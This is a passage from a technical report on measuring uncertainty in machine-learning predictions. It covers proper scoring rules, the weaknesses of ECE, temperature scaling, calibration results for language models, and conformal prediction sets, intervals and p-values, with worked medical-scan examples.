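A scoring rule compares each stated probability directly with its outcome, so it needs no bins. For a yes-or-no outcome y, coded as 1 or 0, and a stated probability p, the two most common rules are:

- Brier score = average of (p − y)²
- Log loss = average of −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both. The log loss for a single case is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

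Both rules are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability achieves the best expected score. The proof for the Brier score is short. Let q be the true probability of the outcome. With probability q the outcome is 1 and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the outcome is 0 and the score is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the stated probability and q is the true probability. Only the first term depends on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. If the true probability is 0.80, stating 0.80 gives an expected score of 0.160, and stating 0.99 gives 0.196.

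Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggerated probabilities. The expected value of the absolute difference |p − y| is q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above 0.5. A forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by stating 100% for an event with a true probability of 60%. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the average absolute difference was 0.354 for the true probabilities and 0.282, a better score, for the version that pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a doctor whose employer judges her by an improper measure, which would give her a reason to report a tumour risk other than the one she believed.

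The expected log loss is −q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero only at p = q, where it reaches its minimum.

The two rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident errors. The Brier score for one case never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit. Log loss is 2.3 if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 10%, 4.6 if it gave 1%, and infinite if it gave 0%, so a single error made with complete certainty makes the average infinite.

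This sensitivity is useful for rare events. In the example where the true risk is 1%, stating 0.1% instead raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% but raises the expected log loss by 25%.

With more than two possible labels, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them, while log loss still uses only the probability of the true label.

### Calibration, resolution and noise

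The Brier score can be split into parts that show why it is high or low. Group the cases by stated probability. Let p_g be the stated probability in group g, o_g the observed frequency in that group and o the observed frequency over all cases. By the same algebra as in the proof, the average score within a group is (p_g − o_g)² + o_g(1 − o_g). Averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its size, gives

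Brier score = average of (p_g − o_g)² − average of (o_g − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is calibration error, which is zero if every stated probability matches the observed frequency. The second is resolution, which lowers the score and is large if the model separates cases with different frequencies. The third is outcome noise, which depends only on the test set and equals the score of a forecast that gives every case the overall frequency.

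For models A, B and C, the outcome is whether the label is right, and the stated probability is the model's confidence. Outcome noise is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three.

| Model | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.228 |

Models A and C have the same ECE, although only model C's confidence helps a radiologist find the errors. Model C has a better Brier score and log loss than model A because these measures also reflect resolution. Model B scores worst on all three measures. Its Brier score is only slightly higher than model A's, but its log loss is far higher because each of its ten errors contributes a loss of 4.6.

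A Brier score on its own is hard to interpret. Calibration error and resolution can offset each other, and the noise term varies between test sets. If half of the patients have a disease, giving everyone a 50% risk scores 0.25. If 1% have it, giving everyone a 1% risk scores about 0.01. The scaled Brier score allows for this:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of the overall frequency).

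It is 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the overall frequency and 1 for perfect predictions. Recalibration raised ADNEX's score from 0.469 to 0.526.

### Is ECE a proper measure?

ECE is not strictly proper, although Van Calster and colleagues rate it as such. Suppose model C's confidences are the true probabilities. Model A's confidence of 0.90 is then wrong for every scan, because the true probability is either 0.975 or 0.60, yet its ECE is 0, the same as model C's.

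In small samples, the wrong probabilities can even get a better ECE than the true ones. Over many random test sets of 100 such scans, ECE would average about 0.024 for model A and 0.028 for model C, because chance deviations can add up across model C's two bins but partly cancel within model A's single bin. ECE is therefore improper by the report's earlier definition.

Replacing every confidence in model C with the average gives model A, since 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.90. Hartline and colleagues prove that this replacement never increases ECE on any test set, because the average of the absolute gaps is always at least as large as the absolute value of the average gap. They show that it also never increases any of the calibration measures known before theirs. *JUCAL* (2026) calls a similar change to a classifier "absurd", because it keeps the accuracy and brings ECE to zero but discards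 all information about individual cases.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate their rating with the simulation described in the previous section. The true probabilities had the lowest ECE in that simulation, at 0.033, but none of the ten distorted versions gave everyone the same probability. With 1,000 people per dataset, a version that gave everyone the overall event rate would have had an ECE of about 0.01, well below that of the true probabilities.

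A high ECE on a large test set is still good evidence that the probabilities are wrong. Probabilities can have a low ECE without being useful, so an evaluator who reports ECE should also report the Brier score or log loss.

### Better estimates of calibration error

Newer methods try to measure calibration alone, without the faults of ECE. The integrated calibration index replaces the bins with a smoothed curve and averages the distance between each stated probability and the curve. The evaluator has to choose a smoothing method instead of bins. For ADNEX, the index fell from 0.094 to 0.014 after recalibration, similar to the fall in ECE from 0.091 to 0.017.

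Tiny changes in the predictions can also cause large changes in ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) demonstrates this with a model that gives two kinds of case a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and one is never positive while the other always is. The model is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases given 0.5 are positive. If it instead gives 0.49 to the kind that is never positive and 0.51 to the kind that always is, ECE without bins jumps from 0 to 0.49. Bins do not remove the problem, since a small change can still move a case into a different bin.

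Hartline and colleagues propose the averaged two-bin calibration error, which avoids such jumps. It splits the cases by stated probability at a boundary between 0 and 1. On each side, it adds up the differences between stated probabilities and outcomes, then squares the sum. It adds the two squares, divides by n² and averages the result over all boundaries. On the 100 scans, the error is 0 for models A and C and 0.0081 for model B.

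This measure is strictly proper. Hartline and colleagues prove that its expected value is the error relative to the true probabilities plus a noise term that doesn't depend on the predictions. Over random test sets of 100 scans, it would average 0.0009 for model A and 0.000675 for model C, so model C, which states the true probabilities, does better. But both figures approach zero as the test set grows, because model A is calibrated too. Even a proper measure of calibration therefore can't replace the Brier score for measuring how informative the probabilities are.

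*V-ECE* (2026) deals with the bias in small samples by separating two steps that ECE combines. It fits a recalibration curve on some cases, then measures on the others how much the curve improves the predictions. If the original probabilities were right, a curve fitted to noise will not improve predictions for new cases, so random variation is no longer mistaken for miscalibration. The estimate tends to be too low instead, because an imperfect curve misses some of the real error. An underestimate is safer than an overestimate for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is miscalibrated at all.

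### Neural networks and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a small, older network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

When they varied the design of the networks, calibration worsened with more layers, wider layers and a weaker penalty on large weights, even where accuracy improved. They attribute this to training, which minimises log loss on the training images. Once a network labels nearly all of those images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and that confidence is too high for new images. In one training run, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on those images rose.

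They also found a simple remedy, called temperature scaling. A neural network calculates a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

probability of label k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held out of training. If the scores for benign, malignant and infection are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% with T = 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% with T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the labels, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

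Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. On a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already only 0.85%, temperature scaling raised it slightly to 0.91%.

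With T = 2.09, model B's confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.90. This turns model B into model A and lowers its log loss from 0.470 to 0.325. Temperature scaling cannot turn model B into model C, because all 100 scans have the same confidence and a single T changes them all equally. It also depends on the held-out cases resembling those the model will be used on.

The trend that Guo and colleagues described did not continue in all later networks. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several newer families, including Vision Transformers, were highly accurate and well calibrated, and the most recent designs remained better calibrated than older ones after temperature scaling. Larger models within a family usually had slightly higher calibration error but made fewer mistakes. The amount of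 training data had no consistent effect. For one model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million training images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network architecture explains much of the difference between families.

### Language models

Language models write text, so an evaluator has to decide what to treat as their confidence. She can use the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, but companies often do not release them. Or she can prompt the model for the probability that its answer is right. This works with any model, but the number may partly depend on the wording of the request.

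ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 200 unpublished questions with four options each, on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each model answered every question three times. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was severely overconfident about spatial questions and exact words.

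Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, is not the best calibrated. They base this on a difference between the two scores that is too small to show at three decimal places. They also treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone, although accuracy and resolution affect it too. Claude Opus 4.6, which they call the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question.

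The human result is better evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always come with better confidence estimates. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% of the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, but the volunteer's Brier score, 0.105, was almost the same as Gemini's. If each had stated their own average accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones far better than Gemini's did.

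The paper also reports that longer reasoning tends to improve calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some of the gain may come from more correct answers rather than better confidence estimates.

Models can be badly overconfident when they work as agents, carrying out several steps to complete a task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on answering questions as agents. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, so it made roughly nine times as many errors as its confidence implied. Like model B's, its confidence could be corrected on average, but nearly all of its answers had a confidence between 90% and 100%, which would give a user little help in choosing which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of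 confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Confidence about tasks not yet attempted is harder to test, because someone has to choose the tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability of success for each, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, so the stated probabilities ranked the conjectures better than chance, but AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities were too high. Overestimates are more likely here because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick those it has overrated.

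*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that current tests are too narrow because they derive from ECE, which was designed for classifiers. When a user asks GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 10, it may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, although each number should come up about 10% of the time. The paper calls this miscalibration, which stretches the term, since the model states no probability and no single answer is right. Its point about agents is closer to the usual meaning of calibration. An agent repeatedly decides whether to act, look for more evidence, check a result or ask for help, and each decision depends on how sure it is. An ECE calculated from the agent's final answers leaves out these earlier decisions.

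## Testing prediction sets and intervals: coverage

The coverage of prediction sets or intervals is the share of cases whose true outcome they contain. On a test set,

measured coverage = (number of cases whose outcome lies in the set or interval) / (number of test cases).

If 930 of 1,000 prediction sets contain the true label, the measured coverage is 93%. The evaluator compares this with the target, 1 − α, where the error level α (alpha) is the share of misses the user allows in advance. If α is 0.1, the target is 90%. If every set contains exactly one label, coverage equals accuracy.

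### Split conformal prediction

Adding labels to each set until their predicted probabilities sum to 1 − α reaches the target coverage only if those probabilities are right. The overconfident model B gives every chosen label a probability of 0.99, so with a target of 99% it would return one label per scan and reach a coverage of only 90%.

Split conformal prediction corrects such errors with the help of labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a simple version:

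1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each of these cases the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, calculate 1 − p for every possible label, and keep each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

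A high score means the model gave the true label a low probability. The threshold therefore determines how low a label's probability can fall before that label may be left out of the prediction set.

Suppose nine calibration scans have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.74, and α is 0.2. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.58. A label stays in the set if its probability is at least 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

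| Benign | Malignant | Infection | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | {benign} |
| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 | {benign, malignant} |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | empty |

The third set is empty because no label has a probability of at least 0.42, and an empty set always counts as a miss. Boman (2026) notes in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that empty sets are common only when the user allows more errors than necessary. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to the ninth score, 0.74. The sets then include every label with a probability of at least 0.26, so the third scan's set becomes {benign, malignant}.

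With α = 0.05, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all three labels. Excluding any label at a 95% coverage target requires at least 19 calibration cases.

### Intervals for numerical outcomes

For a numerical outcome, the score can be the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the true value. The developer finds the threshold q in the same way, and the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q. Suppose a model predicted the diameters of nine tumours with errors of 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.2 mm. With α = 0.2, q is the eighth smallest error, 4.0 mm. If the model predicts 18 mm for a new tumour, the interval runs from 14 to 22 mm.

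All intervals from this version have the same width, even if some tumours are much harder to predict than others. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that developers can choose almost any score, and other scores give widths that vary. One option is to divide each error by the standard deviation that the model states for that case. If the threshold for this score is 2.5, a tumour with a stated standard deviation of 1 mm gets an interval of ±2.5 mm, and one with 3 mm gets ±7.5 mm. Another option is conformalized quantile regression, in which a model predicts a lower and an upper limit and the calibration cases determine how far to move both limits outwards or inwards.

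Prediction intervals are much older than conformal prediction. Ronald Fisher derived one for normally distributed data in 1935, and the name dates from about 1953 (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021, *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*). Most of the classical methods assume a particular distribution. A common shortcut, the plug-in method, also treats estimated quantities as if they were exact. For normally distributed data, the average plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations should contain 95% of new measurements, but it contains only about 91% when the estimates come from ten measurements. If the assumed distribution is right, the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows. Conformal intervals need no assumption about the distribution and reach their target in small samples too.

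### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from the same population are exchangeable. If a sensor wears out, its later readings tend to have larger errors, so its readings are not exchangeable.

We score the nine calibration scans and one new scan by their true labels, and assume that no two scores are equal. Since the order of the scans carries no information, the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has a probability of 1/10.

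The new scan's set contains its true label if the scan's score is no higher than the threshold, the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores. This happens exactly when the new score is among the eight smallest of all ten. The probability is therefore 8/10, the target.

In general, coverage is k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds that level by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise coverage. The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new case. With ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 10 and coverage is 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", k would be 9 and coverage would be 9/11, or 82%.

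The proof holds even for a poor model, but the model must treat the calibration cases and the new case alike, so it must not have been trained on the calibration cases. If it had, their scores would probably be too low, the threshold would be too strict and the sets would leave out the true answer too often.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 80% in the example is an average over both calibration sets and new cases, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. Suppose many hospitals each collect nine calibration scans, calculate a threshold and apply it to one new scan. About 80% of the hospitals will get a prediction set that contains the true label.

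A real hospital would calculate its threshold once and use it for thousands of scans, so its long-run coverage depends on which nine scans it happened to collect. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Vladimir Vovk with the result that this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For nine scans and α = 0.2, the average coverage is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.12. About 7% of hospitals would have long-run coverage below 60%, and another 7% would have coverage above 95%.

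The guarantee doesn't give the probability that one particular set is right, and it doesn't promise 80% for every kind of patient.

### Sampling error in measured coverage

Larger calibration sets reduce this variation. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so it usually lies between 0.88 and 0.92. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

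The evaluator has to estimate the true coverage from test cases. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), which is also about 0.0095. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 0.0134. The table applies the exact formula from Angelopoulos and Bates to a measured coverage of 0.88 when the target is 0.90.

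| Calibration cases | Test cases | Standard deviation | Shortfall of 0.88, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.042 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 4.7 |

With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, a measured coverage of 0.88 could be due to chance, because a method that works perfectly would produce a result that low or lower about 7% of the time. A result of 0.86 would be three standard deviations too low and would indicate a problem. An evaluator who ignored the variation between calibration sets would use a standard deviation of 0.0095 and might wrongly report 0.88 as a significant failure. With 10,000 cases of each kind, 0.88 would also indicate a problem.

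In the third row, the 10,000 test cases determine the threshold's coverage to within about 0.006, so its true coverage is close to 0.88. The method may still be sound, since an unlucky set of 1,000 calibration cases could produce such a threshold. Either way, a hospital that needs 90% coverage from the threshold it uses should recalibrate with more cases.

An evaluator can check the software by splitting 2,000 labelled cases at random into calibration and test halves 100 times and measuring coverage each time. If the target coverage is 0.90, the average over the 100 splits has a standard deviation of 0.0013, so an average of 0.88 would almost certainly mean a programming error.

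Testing coverage on a random split of the data can't show whether it will hold in practice, because the split makes the two halves exchangeable, so even a useless model would pass. Boman argues that papers need not report coverage as a measure of quality in this setting, because any deviation from the target comes from chance or a mistake in the code. Testing coverage in real use requires cases from the place and period in which people will use the model.

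### Why correct coverage proves little

A program can have 90% coverage without giving doctors any useful information. Suppose it ignores the scan, returns {benign, malignant, infection} for a random 90% of patients, and returns an empty set for the other 10%. Its coverage is exactly 90% overall. It is also 90% among young patients, old patients and patients with malignant tumours, because the empty sets are assigned at random.

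A set with all three labels always contains the correct one, so *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) treats the coverage target as a minimum condition that methods must meet before it makes sense to compare their set sizes.

Conformal prediction also meets the coverage target with a worthless model. If the model's scores are random numbers, the threshold lets each label into the set with a probability of about 90%. The sets then contain 2.7 of the three labels on average, as they do for the program that ignores the scan. For this reason, Haußmann and colleagues warn that a coverage test does not show whether a model is correct.

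Coverage can be right at one level and wrong at another. Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution for each outcome, but its errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If the 95% intervals have the right coverage, the 50% intervals contain about 64% of outcomes. Evaluators who take intervals from a predicted distribution should therefore test several levels. Conformal prediction avoids the problem by calculating a separate threshold for each level.

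### Coverage above the target

Coverage can also be too high. If the target is 0.90 and there are 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, chance could explain coverage of 0.92 as easily as 0.88, but coverage of 0.97 means the sets or intervals are larger than they need to be. Tian and colleagues call a method exact if its coverage equals the target and conservative if its coverage is at least the target.

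Rounding can harmlessly push coverage above the target. With nine calibration cases and α = 0.25, k is 7.5 rounded up to 8, so coverage is 80% when the target was 75%. Coverage can also exceed the target because some developers replace each empty set with the most probable label. Every set then contains the model's top prediction, so coverage is at least as high as the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 97%, coverage will be at least 97% even if the target was 90%.

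Very wide intervals are a more serious cause of coverage above the target. In an extreme example from *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used a Gaussian process, a model whose stated uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, to predict wear in a ship's gas turbine at higher speeds than it had trained on. Its intervals contained every outcome, but they were on average twice as wide as the range of outcomes in the dataset. When the researchers tuned the model on the slower speeds, the intervals shrank to 1.39 times the range and coverage fell to 80%, below the target of 95%. The 100% coverage had depended on a setting that the available data could not justify.

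### Coverage after a shift

A shift is a difference between the calibration cases and the cases on which people use the model. It breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies. To check whether a shift has reduced coverage, an evaluator can measure coverage on held-out cases from the calibration period and on recent cases. If only the recent coverage is low by more than sampling error, a shift is the likely cause. If both are low, a programming error or an overlap between training and calibration data is more likely.

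Lawal and colleagues measured how shifts affected 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. They compared a random split with a mild shift, in which the test cases came mostly from one end of the range, and a severe shift, in which they came from conditions the model had barely or never seen. In five datasets, the severe shift required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two, the test cases came from a new type of engine fault and from an air-quality sensor's first winter.

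| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Deep ensemble (five neural networks) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

On the random splits, the conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 in every dataset. After the severe shift, average coverage was between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. These averages come from only seven datasets, and the researchers chose most of the severe shifts to be extreme. Average coverage was 0.46 in the five extrapolation tasks and 0.81 in the other two.

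One of the datasets shows why calibration didn't help. The models learned to predict heating needs from buildings with a glazing ratio of at most 25%, then were tested on buildings with a ratio of 40%. Conformalized quantile regression predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value it had learned for 25%, because its decision trees give a constant value outside their training range. The observed average was 25.4. The calibration step had adjusted the intervals by an amount that suited buildings with less glazing, and only 4% of the outcomes fell inside them.

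The air-quality sensor is the only case from a real deployment over time. The models were trained on data from before December 2004. In one run, conformalized quantile regression covered between 86% and 93% of outcomes in each month from December to March, and a Gaussian process covered between 69% and 74%. On held-out hours from before December, both had covered at least 93%, so testing on those hours would not have revealed the later drop in coverage.

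One of the 12 methods gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new case, and returns an unlimited interval if too few do. After the severe shift, it returned unlimited intervals for 85% of cases on average. Lawal and colleagues count these as abstentions and calculate coverage only for the remaining cases. Coverage stayed near the target except for concrete, where it was 0.67 on about eight predictions per run. Counting the unlimited intervals as successes would have raised the figure for concrete to 0.99. Evaluators therefore need to report coverage together with the answer rate, which is the share of cases for which the method gives a usable interval.

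Exchangeability can also fail without any change in conditions. In one study, researchers had many measurements from each of a set of jet engines. When they drew calibration cases at random from all the measurements, the model had already trained on other measurements from the same engines, so its errors on the calibration cases were smaller than its errors on new engines. Split conformal prediction had a coverage of 0.90 on new engines, compared with 0.96 when the researchers set aside whole engines for calibration. Scans of the same patient would cause the same problem if they were split between training and calibration.

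The loss of coverage is hard to predict from the shift. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks with a target coverage of 90%. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on data from later in the COVID-19 pandemic. Three tasks lost more than 70 percentage points of coverage, four lost between 8 and 19 points, and one lost 0.1 points. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the detected shift had almost no relation to the loss of coverage.

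Lee found that losses tended to be larger when a model relied heavily on a single feature. This was not a reliable warning sign, because the task that lost only 0.1 points also exceeded Lee's alarm level. The worst failures involved transaction numbers, which rarely recurred in the later data. New transactions get new numbers in any year, so some of the loss would probably have occurred without a pandemic.

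If the true outcomes of recent cases are not yet known, a developer can recalibrate using the model's own predicted labels for those cases. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, report that a version of this approach reduced the loss of coverage on three image datasets but made the prediction sets larger.

If outcomes arrive one after another, a program can adjust its intervals after each one. With α = 0.1 and a step of 1 mm, it adds 0.9 mm to the half-width of the interval after a miss and subtracts 0.1 mm after a success. One miss then cancels out nine successes. Adding up all the adjustments over T cases gives

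share of misses = α + (final half-width − initial half-width) / (step × T).

If the half-width grows from 4 to 14 mm over 1,000 cases, the share of misses is 0.1 + 10/1,000 = 0.11, whatever the model or the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) proves limits of this kind for a wide range of adjustment rules. Because the rule forces the long-run average towards the target, an evaluator can learn little about the model from that average. The average can also match the target when one month has frequent misses and several others have needlessly wide intervals, so the evaluator should calculate coverage for each month separately.

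## Intervals and p-values: two ways to state uncertainty

Prediction sets and intervals require choosing an error level in advance. A conformal classifier can postpone that choice by returning a p-value for every possible label. A doctor who can tolerate few misses and a researcher who can tolerate more can then apply different error levels to the same output.

A numerical outcome has too many possible values to list a p-value for each, so conformal regression usually fixes the error level first and then returns an interval. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast this with most machine learning methods, which first make a prediction and may then quantify its uncertainty.

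### Calculating a p-value for each label

The conformal p-value of a label shows how well a new case fits that label, compared with how well the calibration cases fit their true labels. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the formula

p-value of a label = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's score + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration cases. The score is again 1 minus the probability the model gives to the label, so a high score means a poor fit. The "+ 1" counts the new case itself.

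The nine calibration scores from the previous section are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.74. For a new scan, the model outputs probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

| Label | Probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41, 0.58, 0.74 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Malignant | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Infection | 0.05 | 0.95 | none | 1/10 = 0.1 |

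With nine calibration cases, no p-value can be lower than 0.1, however badly a label fits.

A small p-value is evidence against a hypothesis, which researchers often describe as "this label is the true one". In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prefer the more exact hypothesis that the calibration cases and the new case with this label attached are exchangeable. A p-value can therefore be small because the label is wrong or because the scan comes from a different population, for example from a new type of scanner.

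### From p-values to prediction sets

To turn the p-values into a prediction set, the user keeps every label whose p-value is greater than α.

| α | Target coverage | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | {benign, malignant, infection} |
| 0.1 | 90% | {benign, malignant} |
| 0.2 | 80% | {benign} |
| 0.4 | 60% | empty |

The threshold method in the previous section would give the same sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree. The threshold method leaves out a label when k, the number of calibration scores lower than the label's score, is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). The p-value is 1 − k/(n + 1), so it is at most α in exactly those cases.

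Statisticians call this correspondence between sets and tests a duality. Tibshirani and colleagues trace it to at least 1975 for prediction sets, and to Jerzy Neyman in 1937 for confidence intervals. The textbook prediction interval for linear regression is another example, since it contains every value that a t-test would not reject.

The duality also explains conformal intervals. In the previous section, a model predicted a diameter of 18 mm, and the largest of its nine calibration errors were 3.0, 4.0 and 5.2 mm. A diameter of 21.5 mm would mean an error of 3.5 mm. Two calibration errors are at least that large, so its p-value is (2 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 3/10. A diameter of 24 mm would mean an error of 6 mm, which is larger than all nine, so its p-value is 1/10. The diameters with p-values above 0.2 are those from 14 to 22 mm, which is the 80% interval. The program finds the two ends directly,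 without testing each diameter.

### Conformal confidence and credibility

Some users want a single label and a statement of how certain it is. A conformal classifier can return the label with the largest p-value, together with two numbers:

- Conformal confidence = 1 − second-largest p-value
- Credibility = largest p-value

For the scan above, the label is "benign", the conformal confidence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the credibility is 0.4. The conformal confidence is the highest target coverage at which the set contains only one label. The credibility is the error level at which the set becomes empty.

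High conformal confidence means that the other labels fit badly. Low credibility means that even the best label fits badly, which can happen when the case is unlike the calibration cases. For example, a classifier trained on tumours might reject "malignant" and "infection" for a scan of a healthy organ, but "benign" would not fit either. The prediction "benign" would then look safe to someone who checked only its conformal confidence.

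In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) illustrate this with iris flowers. They used 24 plants of known species to predict from sepal length whether a 25th was *Iris setosa* or *Iris versicolor*. The 25th plant had the longest sepal of all. They compared three scores. The first uses the distances to the most similar plants of each species, and the second uses the distance from the species' average. The third uses a simplified support-vector machine, which checks which side of a dividing band the plant falls on.

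| Score | p-value, *setosa* | p-value, *versicolor* | Conformal confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest plants | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Species average | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Dividing band | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

All three scores lead to the correct answer, *versicolor*, but the credibility ranges from 0.08 to 1. The second score gives a low credibility because the sepal is far from both species' averages. The third score gives a high credibility because it depends only on the side of the band, and a very long sepal is on the correct side for *versicolor*.

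Low credibility is therefore a useful warning only if the score measures how unusual a case is. The score used for the scans does this poorly. If someone uploaded a photograph of a chair and the model gave "benign" a probability of 0.97, the score would be 0.03 and the credibility would be 1. With this score, low credibility mainly means that the model has split its probability among several labels.

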